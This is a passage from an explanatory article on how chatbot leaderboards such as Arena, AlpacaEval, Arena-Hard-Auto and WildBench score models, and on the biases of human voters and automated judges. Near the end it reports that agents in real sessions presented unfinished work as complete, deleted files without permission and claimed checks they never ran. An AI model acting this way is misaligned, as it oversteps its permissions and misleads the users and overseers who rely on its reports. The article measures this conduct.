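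GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. This makes sense because a strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of Australia correctly, which gives the visitor no reason to prefer either answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Ties were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps and about equally common in the rest.

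The evidence is fairly convincing that a tie often reflects the prompt more than the models. Arena's order is nearly the same without ties, so this doesn't mean the order is wrong, but the sizes of the gaps between scores are much less certain. Another way to handle ties is a 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry by the statistician Roger Davidson. It puts the chances of a win, a loss and a tie in the proportions e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν, where d is the difference in scores and ν is a separate measure of how readily the pair ties. The odds of a win against a loss depend only on d, so frequent ties don't automatically shrink the gap.

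### Close relatives

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether one score per model is enough, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They started from an objection in the theory of choice that the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. He imagined someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. Because the recordings are so alike, the listener compares them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. Chatbots also come in families of near-copies, such as an old and a new version of one model.

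Before using any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair as versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same company, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry equation:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated pairs, and if Bradley-Terry is right, it should also be 1 for related ones. Excluding ties, k was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Votes between related models were therefore more one-sided than the scores implied, and the effect was larger for more closely related models. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% chance of winning to 57%, and a predicted 70% chance to 76%.

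Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 battles between them that produced a winner. The two models' results against the same other opponents implied that it would win 60.3%. The observed share corresponds to a lead of about 105 Arena points, and the implied share to about 73. With so many votes, chance alone would rarely move the observed share by more than about one percentage point.

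A simpler check compared direct results with those implied by shared opponents and gave much the same answer. Arena's smaller 2025 release did too, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, although it has too few votes to estimate each one precisely. The most likely cause is that related models write alike. In the 2025 data, similarity of wording predicted one-sided votes so well that knowing the models' families added almost nothing. In the 2024 data, the family labels still improved the predictions, so similar wording may not be the whole explanation. Bakshi and colleagues also couldn't rule out that visitors differ in how much they like qualities that related models share.

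The figure of 1.37 depends on leaving ties out. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The problem is therefore smaller on the default leaderboard than in the results without ties, partly because two imperfections offset each other.

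Correcting for family relationships barely changed the overall order. Models moved by 2.2 points on average, and none by more than 8, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. People choosing between products from different companies can therefore ignore the error, but it matters to developers who want to know whether a new version beats the old one. They can avoid it by collecting direct votes between the two versions. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected.

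### Stable odds and independent votes

Bradley-Terry also assumes that a model's chances against a given opponent don't change over time. Chen and colleagues found steady results for fixed pairs of models, which supports this assumption. When Bakshi and colleagues allowed every model a new score each week, the multipliers for relatives hardly changed, so drifting scores don't explain those multipliers either.

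The assumption that votes are independent is more doubtful. If each vote were an independent coin toss with the predicted odds, the results for different pairs would vary around the predictions by a known amount. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times the expected variance in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. An interval based on coin tossing would have to be about 31% wider in 2024 and 6% wider in 2025 to allow for the extra variation. Some of the extra variation probably comes from models that do better against particular opponents than their scores predict.

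### Why other models affect a model's rank

Such exceptions can make a model's rank depend on which other models are on the list. Fleisig and colleagues explain this with a result from Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that Bradley-Terry implicitly ranks candidates by the Borda count. In a Borda election with ten candidates, each voter gives ten points to a first choice, nine to a second and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. The Borda count produces the same order as ranking candidates by their average chance of beating the others.

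If every pair of models meets equally often, ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate. The regression chooses scores so that each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A model with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins.

Adding an irrelevant model can reverse the order of two others, as this invented example shows. A beats B in 52% of their battles. Against a third model, C, A wins 60% and B wins 70%. A's average win rate is 56% and B's is 59%, so B ranks first, although A wins more of their direct battles. Against a fourth model, D, added later, A wins 75% and B wins 60%. A's average rises to 62.3% and B's to 59.3%, so A takes first place even though the votes between A and B have not changed.

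If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, the order of two models would not depend on which other models were included, because the better one would do better against every opponent. Real models have uneven strengths, so their order can change. Fleisig and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by removing one family of models at a time from a public release of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Including a family moved some of the other models up or down by one to four places relative to one another. Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model.

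Part of that movement is noise, since removing a family also removes votes. Fleisig and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of battles at random, which accounted for only some of the shifts. For 38% of models, the presence or absence of one other model made a bigger difference than random removal could.

The full text leaderboard has about 90 times as many votes, so noise should be a much smaller problem there. But a model's place would still depend on which other models are entered, and a developer could exploit this by entering well-chosen ones. Arena also regularly retires old models from battles and adds new ones, with five joining the text leaderboard in the four days after 18 November 2026. Small shifts in score can change a model's place because the scores are so close. On the mid-November list, the 31 models from 20th to 50th place were within 16 points of one another.

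## What human votes reward and what they miss

The Bradley-Terry model treats every vote the same, whether the visitor checked the facts in both answers or just liked the one with tidier headings. To find out what votes reflect, researchers have compared them with expert opinion, correct answers and the style of the winning text.

### Votes against experts and correct answers

Chiang and colleagues made the first check of visitors' votes against expert judgment in their 2024 paper on Arena. They sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, looked up the facts and chose the better answer in each battle without seeing the models' names. Visitors agreed with an individual expert 72% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about 79% of the time on one set and 90% on the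 other, so visitors did only somewhat worse than a second expert. However, GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than either opponent, and agreement is probably lower when two leading models are compared.

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because many problems have one right answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer in the voting data LMArena released in July 2025, and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark both responses to each. The two graders agreed on 2,143 of these battles. In 23% of those, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise arithmetic, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The true error rate may be higher, since the 630 battles the graders disagreed on were probably the hardest to check.

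Both responses were correct in 67% of the battles, and voters still named a winner in 56% of those. By these figures, voters chose between two correct answers about 800 times and preferred a correct answer to a wrong one only about 365 times. So even in mathematics, most of the decisive votes measure something other than correctness. Votes between two correct answers can still be useful, since one explanation can be much clearer than the other.

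How much voters' mistakes affect the ranking depends on whether they are random. Suppose one model gives the better answer in 60% of battles and voters pick the worse answer by accident 26% of the time. The model then wins 54.8% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from about 70 Arena points to about 33, but it still ranks first. With enough votes, random mistakes don't change the order. If the mistakes favour long or confident answers, however, models that write such answers gain points, and more votes won't correct the error.

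### Auditing the facts

In July 2026 Arena began checking facts separately from preferences. It randomly samples battles, splits each answer into claims and keeps those that are verifiable on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is factual, which Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines as true according to credible sources on the internet. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

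An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are false. Refusing to answer therefore carries no penalty on the factuality measure, although Arena reports that uninformative refusals do badly with voters. To keep evasive models from reaching the top, Arena fits one set of scores to both factuality comparisons and human votes, weighted 25% and 75%. At launch, the default ranking still used human preference alone, and visitors had to select the combined one.

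The first audit covered more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, 87% of claims were true, and answers had five claims on average. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one false claim. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models with the highest preference scores lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level.

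The audit uses AI agents to check claims, and these agents may share some mistakes with the models they check. It also averages over claims, so an answer can dilute a serious error with several trivial truths. Despite these weaknesses, the audit is strong evidence that an Arena score should not be read as a measure of accuracy. A visitor rarely has time to check five claims in each of two answers, and a long, detailed answer can look well informed even when some of the details are wrong.

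### How style control works

Arena's older remedy doesn't check facts. Style control estimates how much the length and formatting of answers affect votes, then removes that effect from the scores. LMSYS introduced it in August 2024 by adding four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

The first x term compares the lengths of the two answers in a battle, and the others compare how many headings, lists and pieces of bold text they contain. Each is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, so a 600-word answer against a 400-word one gets a length difference of 200/1,000, or 0.2. LMSYS then scaled the four features so that one unit is a standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between battles.

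The regression estimates the b coefficients and the s scores from the same votes. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than their opponents', the regression attributes that advantage to length, and the s scores describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Arena says it uses Bradley-Terry partly because such terms are easy to add. LMArena's open-source ranking code includes them, so outsiders can repeat the adjustment on released votes.

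Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while no formatting coefficient exceeded 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer had 1.28 times the odds of winning, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. That advantage is equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

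After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked close to much larger ones, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Many users had found it odd that a small, cheap model could match the best ones, and its long, well-formatted answers were evidently part of the reason it ranked so high.

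LMArena later extended the method to emotion, after noticing that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Sentiment control adds terms for each answer's tone and use of emoji, so a model doesn't gain points just for sounding more cheerful than its opponent. Tone is harder to measure than length because a person or another model has to label it, and errors in the labels leave some of tone's effect in the scores.

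### Whether style is a bias

A longer answer may win because it contains a step that the shorter one left out. Style control's regression then removes some genuine quality along with the padding, so it doesn't show that voters are wrong to like long answers. In the G20 example, the user asked for more than 1,200 words, so an essay of 1,250 words meets the request and one of 900 doesn't. Style control discounts part of a vote cast for that reason, even though the visitor was judging substance.

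Arena maintains that there is nothing wrong with rewarding style, since formatting and prose are part of communicating well, but it worries that an attractive answer can hide clear errors. Developers also have an incentive to exploit voters' tastes. One example is a 2025 experimental version of Llama 4, which Meta had customised to optimise for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

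Voters' tastes also differ. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the explanation style of the mathematical answers. When voters chose between two correct answers, 50% of the winners were concise and 48% were elaborate, giving context beyond the minimum. Clear formal structure, such as steps or tables, appeared in 39% of the winners. The two answers in these battles shared fewer style traits than answers paired at random, with an average overlap of 0.3 against 0.5, where 1 means identical traits. Voters were apparently responding to the contrast in style, but they didn't all prefer the same style. A single length coefficient averages these tastes, so it corrects too much for some voters and in the wrong direction for others.

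Style control still makes practical sense because users can usually get shorter answers or more headings by asking, but they can't make a model more knowledgeable that way. The adjusted ranking is therefore the better guide for most people choosing between models, while the unadjusted one is useful to a company that wants to know how the public will react to a chatbot in its default style.

### One score for people who want different things

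Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single Bradley-Terry ranking can systematically misrepresent users who favour fundamentally different behaviour. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and aim for leaderboards that remain stable when the user population is mixed.

Jung and colleagues sorted the 2025 votes into 53 prompt categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It fell to 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall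 and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

These rankings use win rates within a category, not Bradley-Terry scores, and some categories have few votes, so part of the differences comes from chance and from which opponents each model happened to face. But MiniMax-M1's record is much too one-sided to be chance, and the model also ranked fourth for accuracy on the mathematical problems. Someone choosing a chatbot for mathematics from the overall list alone would have passed over one of the best.

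For some prompts, it is unclear what a better answer would be. Jung and colleagues identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, such as which side is right in a war. Only 6% of the answers took a position instead of presenting several viewpoints. Those answers won 54% of the 81 battles that included one and ended with a winner. With so few battles, the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 65%, so the data don't show whether voters prefer balanced answers. If voters choose the side they agree with, a change in who visits Arena could change the result.

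Other votes seem close to arbitrary. More than 1,000 prompts in the release were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with 72.5% for all prompts, even though two replies to a greeting hardly differ. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that easy prompts produce more ties, unless voters judge replies to greetings by taste. Jung and colleagues regard these votes as noise. Some may reflect a real preference for a warmer welcome, but in either case they don't help someone choose a model for work.

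### Voters' rising standards

A vote also depends on when the visitor casts it. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of unchanged models and compared each pair only with itself over time, so the arrival of new models couldn't distort the result. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. These votes replaced ones that would have named a winner, while the share of ties hardly changed.

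Harder prompts don't explain much of the increase. It was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. Fussier newcomers explain only part of it, because individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 whom the researchers could follow by network address for at least a month. The chance that a newcomer's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

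The likely cause is that people got used to better chatbots. Using a strong model in one battle didn't make a visitor harsher in the next, so any such change happens slowly. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether voters wanted higher quality or had become better at noticing flaws, and they had no record of which chatbots people used elsewhere.

As a result, constant satisfaction can hide a great deal of progress. By August 2024 the average model on Arena was 245 points stronger than in May 2023, which gives it a 78% chance of beating the earlier average. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles had gone from 19.4% to 20.6%.

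Voters' choices between two answers changed much less than their use of "both are bad". From January to August 2024, the stronger model in each pair had a share of decisive votes that changed by 0.00 points a month, with uncertainty allowing a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but Arena had few votes and few models then.

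The difference makes sense if voters have a minimum standard and choose "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below it. As their standards rise, they reject more pairs, but they don't necessarily change which answer they prefer in the rest. The model ranking depends on those preferences, so a gradual rise in standards leaves it largely intact. But a "both are bad" vote compares the answers with the standard, so a 20% rejection rate in 2024 means something different from the same rate in 2023.

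The gaps between models' scores are less reliable than their order. If a ranking counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues' own ratings do, a rise in such votes brings the scores closer together. A model that wins two-thirds of decisive votes against another leads by 83 points if 70% of all votes are decisive. If that share falls to 56%, a drop about as large as the one in 2024, the lead shrinks to 66 points even though nobody's preferences have changed.

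Absolute verdicts remain usable if evaluators measure the change in voters' standards and subtract it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that never changed. Seventeen appeared to be getting worse, with "both are bad" votes rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. The researchers then estimated how harshly people voted each month, using only battles that didn't involve the model being assessed. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. The method depends on keeping some old models in the battles as a reference, but Arena regularly retires old models.

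### Agents and tasks too long for a quick vote

All of this evidence concerns answers that a visitor can read in a few minutes. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a job in many steps, may take much longer to finish. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gives a median of one hour per task for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. Few visitors would wait for two agents to finish the same job and then inspect both sets of files.

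In June 2026 Arena therefore launched an agent leaderboard that doesn't use pairwise votes. A user gives a job to a single agent, and Arena picks the model behind it at random. A model's result is the average outcome of its sessions minus the average for a baseline mix of models. Arena explains that random assignment makes this an experiment. Over many sessions, no model should have an advantage from getting easier jobs or less fussy users.

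The first version averaged five signals:

- confirmed success, based on the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button
- praise versus complaint in the user's messages
- steerability, or whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction
- bash recovery, or how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- tool hallucination, or whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

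The first three are still human judgments, but they come from people who needed the work done and had time to try the result. That makes them better evidence than a vote from someone comparing chatbots out of curiosity. The other two come from the agent's record and don't depend on what the user noticed.

Two of the signals originally gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes. Steerability covered only the moments after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Bash recovery similarly ignored sessions without errors. According to LMArena's leaderboard changelog, the site extended steerability in September 2026 to every turn it could judge, and in October it replaced bash recovery with the number of failures per command. An LLM judge now decides which failures were the agent's fault. Many models' scores shifted after the October change.

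On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the text leaderboard but seventh on the Coding Index, which covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The two lists cover different kinds of work and use different scoring methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference in Gemini's rank comes from quick votes. Still, a high rank for chat is weak evidence of how well a model handles long coding jobs. The index's signals also produce different rankings. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.

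User feedback misses failures that the user can't see. In its agent sessions, Arena found some cases of what it calls bluffing, in which an agent leaves part of a job undone but presents the result as complete. A user who believes the agent may well click "approve".

The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, measures failures of this kind. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists its three signals as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first index compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena found that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. Neither a good record on these signals nor strong work guarantees the other. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, ranked only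 13th on the Coding Index in November, despite its high score on the Alignment Index in October.

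## How an automated judge scores answers

An LLM judge replaces the visitor's vote with a procedure that researchers write in advance. They decide what the judge reads, whether it must explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, which verdicts it can give and how those verdicts become a score. Many of these choices are meant to counter a known bias, and some work much better than others.

### What the judge reads and writes

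Zheng and colleagues described three formats in 2023: pairwise comparison, grading one answer at a time, and reference-guided grading, in which the judge also gets a solution to check answers against. Pairwise comparison can detect smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Grading one answer at a time requires fewer judgments, but the grades may shift if the judge changes. MT-Bench uses grading for its main score. GPT-4 grades a model's answers to both turns of all 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades.

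A judge can accept a wrong answer even when it can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it the same two models' answers to each question in both orders. With the basic prompt, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but GPT-4 often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. Having GPT-4 solve the problem separately and adding that solution to the judge's prompt worked best, with 3 failures.

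Arena-Hard-Auto uses a method close to the second. Li and colleagues instruct the judge to write its own answer first, then compare both models' answers with it and correct any mistakes. The judge then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The models' answers can still mislead the judge, because they are already in the prompt when it writes its own.

Most of these benchmarks have the judge write an analysis before its verdict. A language model writes text in order, so the analysis can influence the verdict only if it comes first. AlpacaEval skips the analysis. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, names the better answer with a single token, and software reads the probability the judge gave each choice. A 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a win, which preserves some of the judge's uncertainty.

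| | What the judge produces | Order of the answers | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An explanation and a grade from 1 to 10 | One answer at a time | Average grade |
| AlpacaEval | A probability that the tested model's answer is better | Random | Average probability, with a correction for length |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Its own answer, a comparison and one of five verdicts | Both orders | Weighted share of wins |
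| WB-Score | Strengths, weaknesses and a grade from 1 to 10 | One answer at a time | Average rescaled grade |
| WB-Reward | An analysis of both answers and one of five verdicts | Not stated in the paper | Average reward from −1 to +1 |

### Weighted wins on Arena-Hard-Auto

Arena-Hard-Auto's judge rates one answer as significantly better than the other, slightly better, or about the same. It compares the answers to each of the 500 prompts twice, in opposite orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. In the original code, a "significantly better" verdict counts as three wins and a "slightly better" verdict as one. A Bradley-Terry regression then converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline model.

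Suppose a model's answers are judged much better than the baseline's on one task, slightly better on a second, equal on a third and slightly worse on a fourth, with the same verdicts in both orders. In each order, the much better answer counts as three wins, so the model has four wins, one tie and one loss. If the tie counts as half a win, its score is 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. Without the weighting, it would be 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

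Arena-Hard-Auto's second version keeps the five verdicts, according to Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software package that runs several of these benchmarks with any judge. It has 750 prompts and uses a separate baseline model for creative writing. JudgeArena's own default is more gradual. The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability:

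P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (s_B − s_A)))

If B scores 8 and A scores 6, B gets a 65% chance of being the better answer. If B scores 10 and A scores 1, it gets 94%, so a clear preference counts for more than a narrow one.

### WildBench's checklists

WildBench's checklists, which two models drafted and people reviewed, give the judge the same criteria for every answer to a task. Without them, it might reward one G20 essay for its vocabulary and mark down another for lacking data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this kind of drift. When judges wrote one list of criteria for each question and reused it for every pair of answers, their preference changed with the order of the answers 16.1% less often.

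That result supports the idea behind WildBench's checklists, but consistent criteria can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues tested whether the checklists brought WB-Score closer to Arena's ranking, and the correlation rose modestly, from 0.905 to 0.925.

### WB-Score

WB-Score is the average of (S − 5) × 2, where S is the judge's grade, so it can range from −8 to 10. Lin and colleagues multiply it by ten in their results table, so GPT-4o's 65.3 corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3.

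Lin and colleagues introduced the rescaling to separate the models more clearly. It doubles the gaps between models, but it also doubles the random error, so it can't make the test any better at telling two models apart. The original grades fall within a narrow range. Even Gemma 2B, a very small model that came last of 40 on WB-Reward, has an average grade of about 5.3, which counts as fair under the judge's instructions.

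### WB-Reward and the length rule

WB-Reward scores an answer by how the judge rates it against a baseline model's answer: +1 for much better, +0.5 for slightly better, 0 for equal, −0.5 for slightly worse and −1 for much worse. The judge has instructions to declare ties sparingly, whereas Arena's visitors declare them often.

Lin and colleagues average the results of comparisons against three baseline models of different strength: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4o's rewards, multiplied by 100, were 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3, so its overall WB-Reward was 35.7.

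An optional rule discourages long answers by changing the verdict to a tie when the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the other. The table shows this rule applied to the same four verdicts as before, against one baseline model.

| Verdict on the tested model's answer | Reward | Reward if the slight win came from an overlong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | +1 | +1 |
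| Slightly better | +0.5 | 0 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Mean** | **0.25** | **0.125** |

The rule also applies to the baseline model. If its slight win on the fourth task came from an overlong answer too, that verdict would become a tie and the mean would return to 0.25.

Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and recommended 500, but there is little evidence that the rule helps. Across 14 models, WB-Reward's correlation with Arena scores was 0.973 without the rule and 0.976 with it. The rule does not change "much better" verdicts, however long the winning answer is, and WB-Score has no length correction.

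A fixed number of characters also suits some tasks better than others. If one G20 essay won slightly because only it reached the length the user asked for, the rule could cancel the win.

### When the two WildBench measures disagree

WB-Score and WB-Reward use the same tasks, checklists and judge, but they can rank models differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth on WB-Reward, yet at least four models below it had higher WB-Scores, including Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus.

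Newer judges have the same problem. Feng and colleagues compared judges' direct scores with their pairwise choices on the same answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods agreed on 68.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, but on only 32.5% when all the answers came from one model. Some of this disagreement is probably because a judge can give two similar answers the same score but still prefer one when comparing them directly. For two closely matched models, which one ranks higher could easily depend on the method.

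WildBench's leaderboard later added a third measure, WB-Elo. According to *WB-Elo Computation*, a technical note, it turns individual WildBench scores into virtual battles and uses them to update the models' existing Arena ratings. A model that isn't on Arena starts at 1,000. The method may give a better estimate for a new model, but agreement between WB-Elo and Arena is weak evidence of WildBench's accuracy, because Arena's ratings are part of the calculation.

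### Position bias

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer because of the answer's place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude v1 on 23.8%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

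In 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a larger test of 13 newer models as judges. They took 650 questions from WildChat and RewardBench 2, a test set for models that grade answers, and collected six answers to each question. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of widely varying ability. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared every pair of answers to a question in both orders. The table shows how often the two verdicts contradicted each other.

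| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Human graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These figures combine position bias with random variation, since a judge may change its verdict even if the order stays the same. The human figures also include disagreement between people, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students. A single student judging both orders would probably have been more consistent, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a steadier judge than a person.

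When Arena-Hard-Auto compares a model with a much weaker or stronger baseline, the comparison is closer to the easy pairs. A developer choosing between two versions of one model faces something closer to the hard pairs, and even the best judge in the study contradicted itself on a quarter of those.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders corrects well for a constant preference for the first answer, because each model benefits from it once. But if the two verdicts contradict each other, they don't reliably show which answer is preferred. Zheng and colleagues' method treats such a pair as a tie. Arena-Hard-Auto counts both verdicts, so a model with a significant win in one order and a slight loss in the other gets three wins and one loss. AlpacaEval's random order needs half as many judgments, and the preference should balance out over 805 prompts, but each comparison is noisier.

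Using a panel of judges makes verdicts slightly more consistent. A panel of three strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a contradiction rate of 6.7% on easy pairs and 24.5% on hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for its best member. Having copies of one model debate the answers made verdicts less consistent in three of Feng and colleagues' four main comparisons. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, contradictions on easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. More reasoning before the verdict improved consistency slightly.

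### Length bias and its corrections

Early automated judges often preferred longer answers even when the extra text added no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and inserted the reworded list before the original one. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo was much more prone to this bias as a judge on AlpacaEval. The baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. When they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, its win rate against its usual answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%, so a developer could gain 14 points by adding one sentence to the prompt.

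Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, they fit this regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The θ terms are the models' general strengths. In the middle term, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ_m is the effect of length on this model's results. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which may affect one model more than the other.

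Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate over all 805 instructions. As with an ordinary win rate, a model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a 70% result into 30%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% for the concise answers to 51.6% for the detailed ones. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. The correction was less complete for some other models. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its uncorrected win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, and its corrected rate still rose from 25.3% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly reports that changing the length instructions moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

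Arena-Hard-Auto instead uses the style control that Arena applies to human votes. Li and colleagues tested it by giving models different instructions about style. These are their results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
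| Never use formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Style control removed the detailed answers' nine-point advantage, but it also took ten points from the heavily formatted answers, which the judge had rated almost the same as the usual ones. The regression estimates an average effect of formatting across models and subtracts it even when the formatting did not raise a model's score. It therefore works well against padding but can penalise a model for harmless formatting. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where asking for detail gave the highest score without style control and giving no instruction gave the highest score with it.

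As with human votes, correcting for length can remove some of the credit an answer earns for quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a win rate into desirability, which covers correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. Its experiments suggest that longer answers win because they contain more information. A length correction is still useful on a public leaderboard, because without one developers could easily raise their scores by making answers longer.

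### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they concluded that they had too little data to establish a general bias. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

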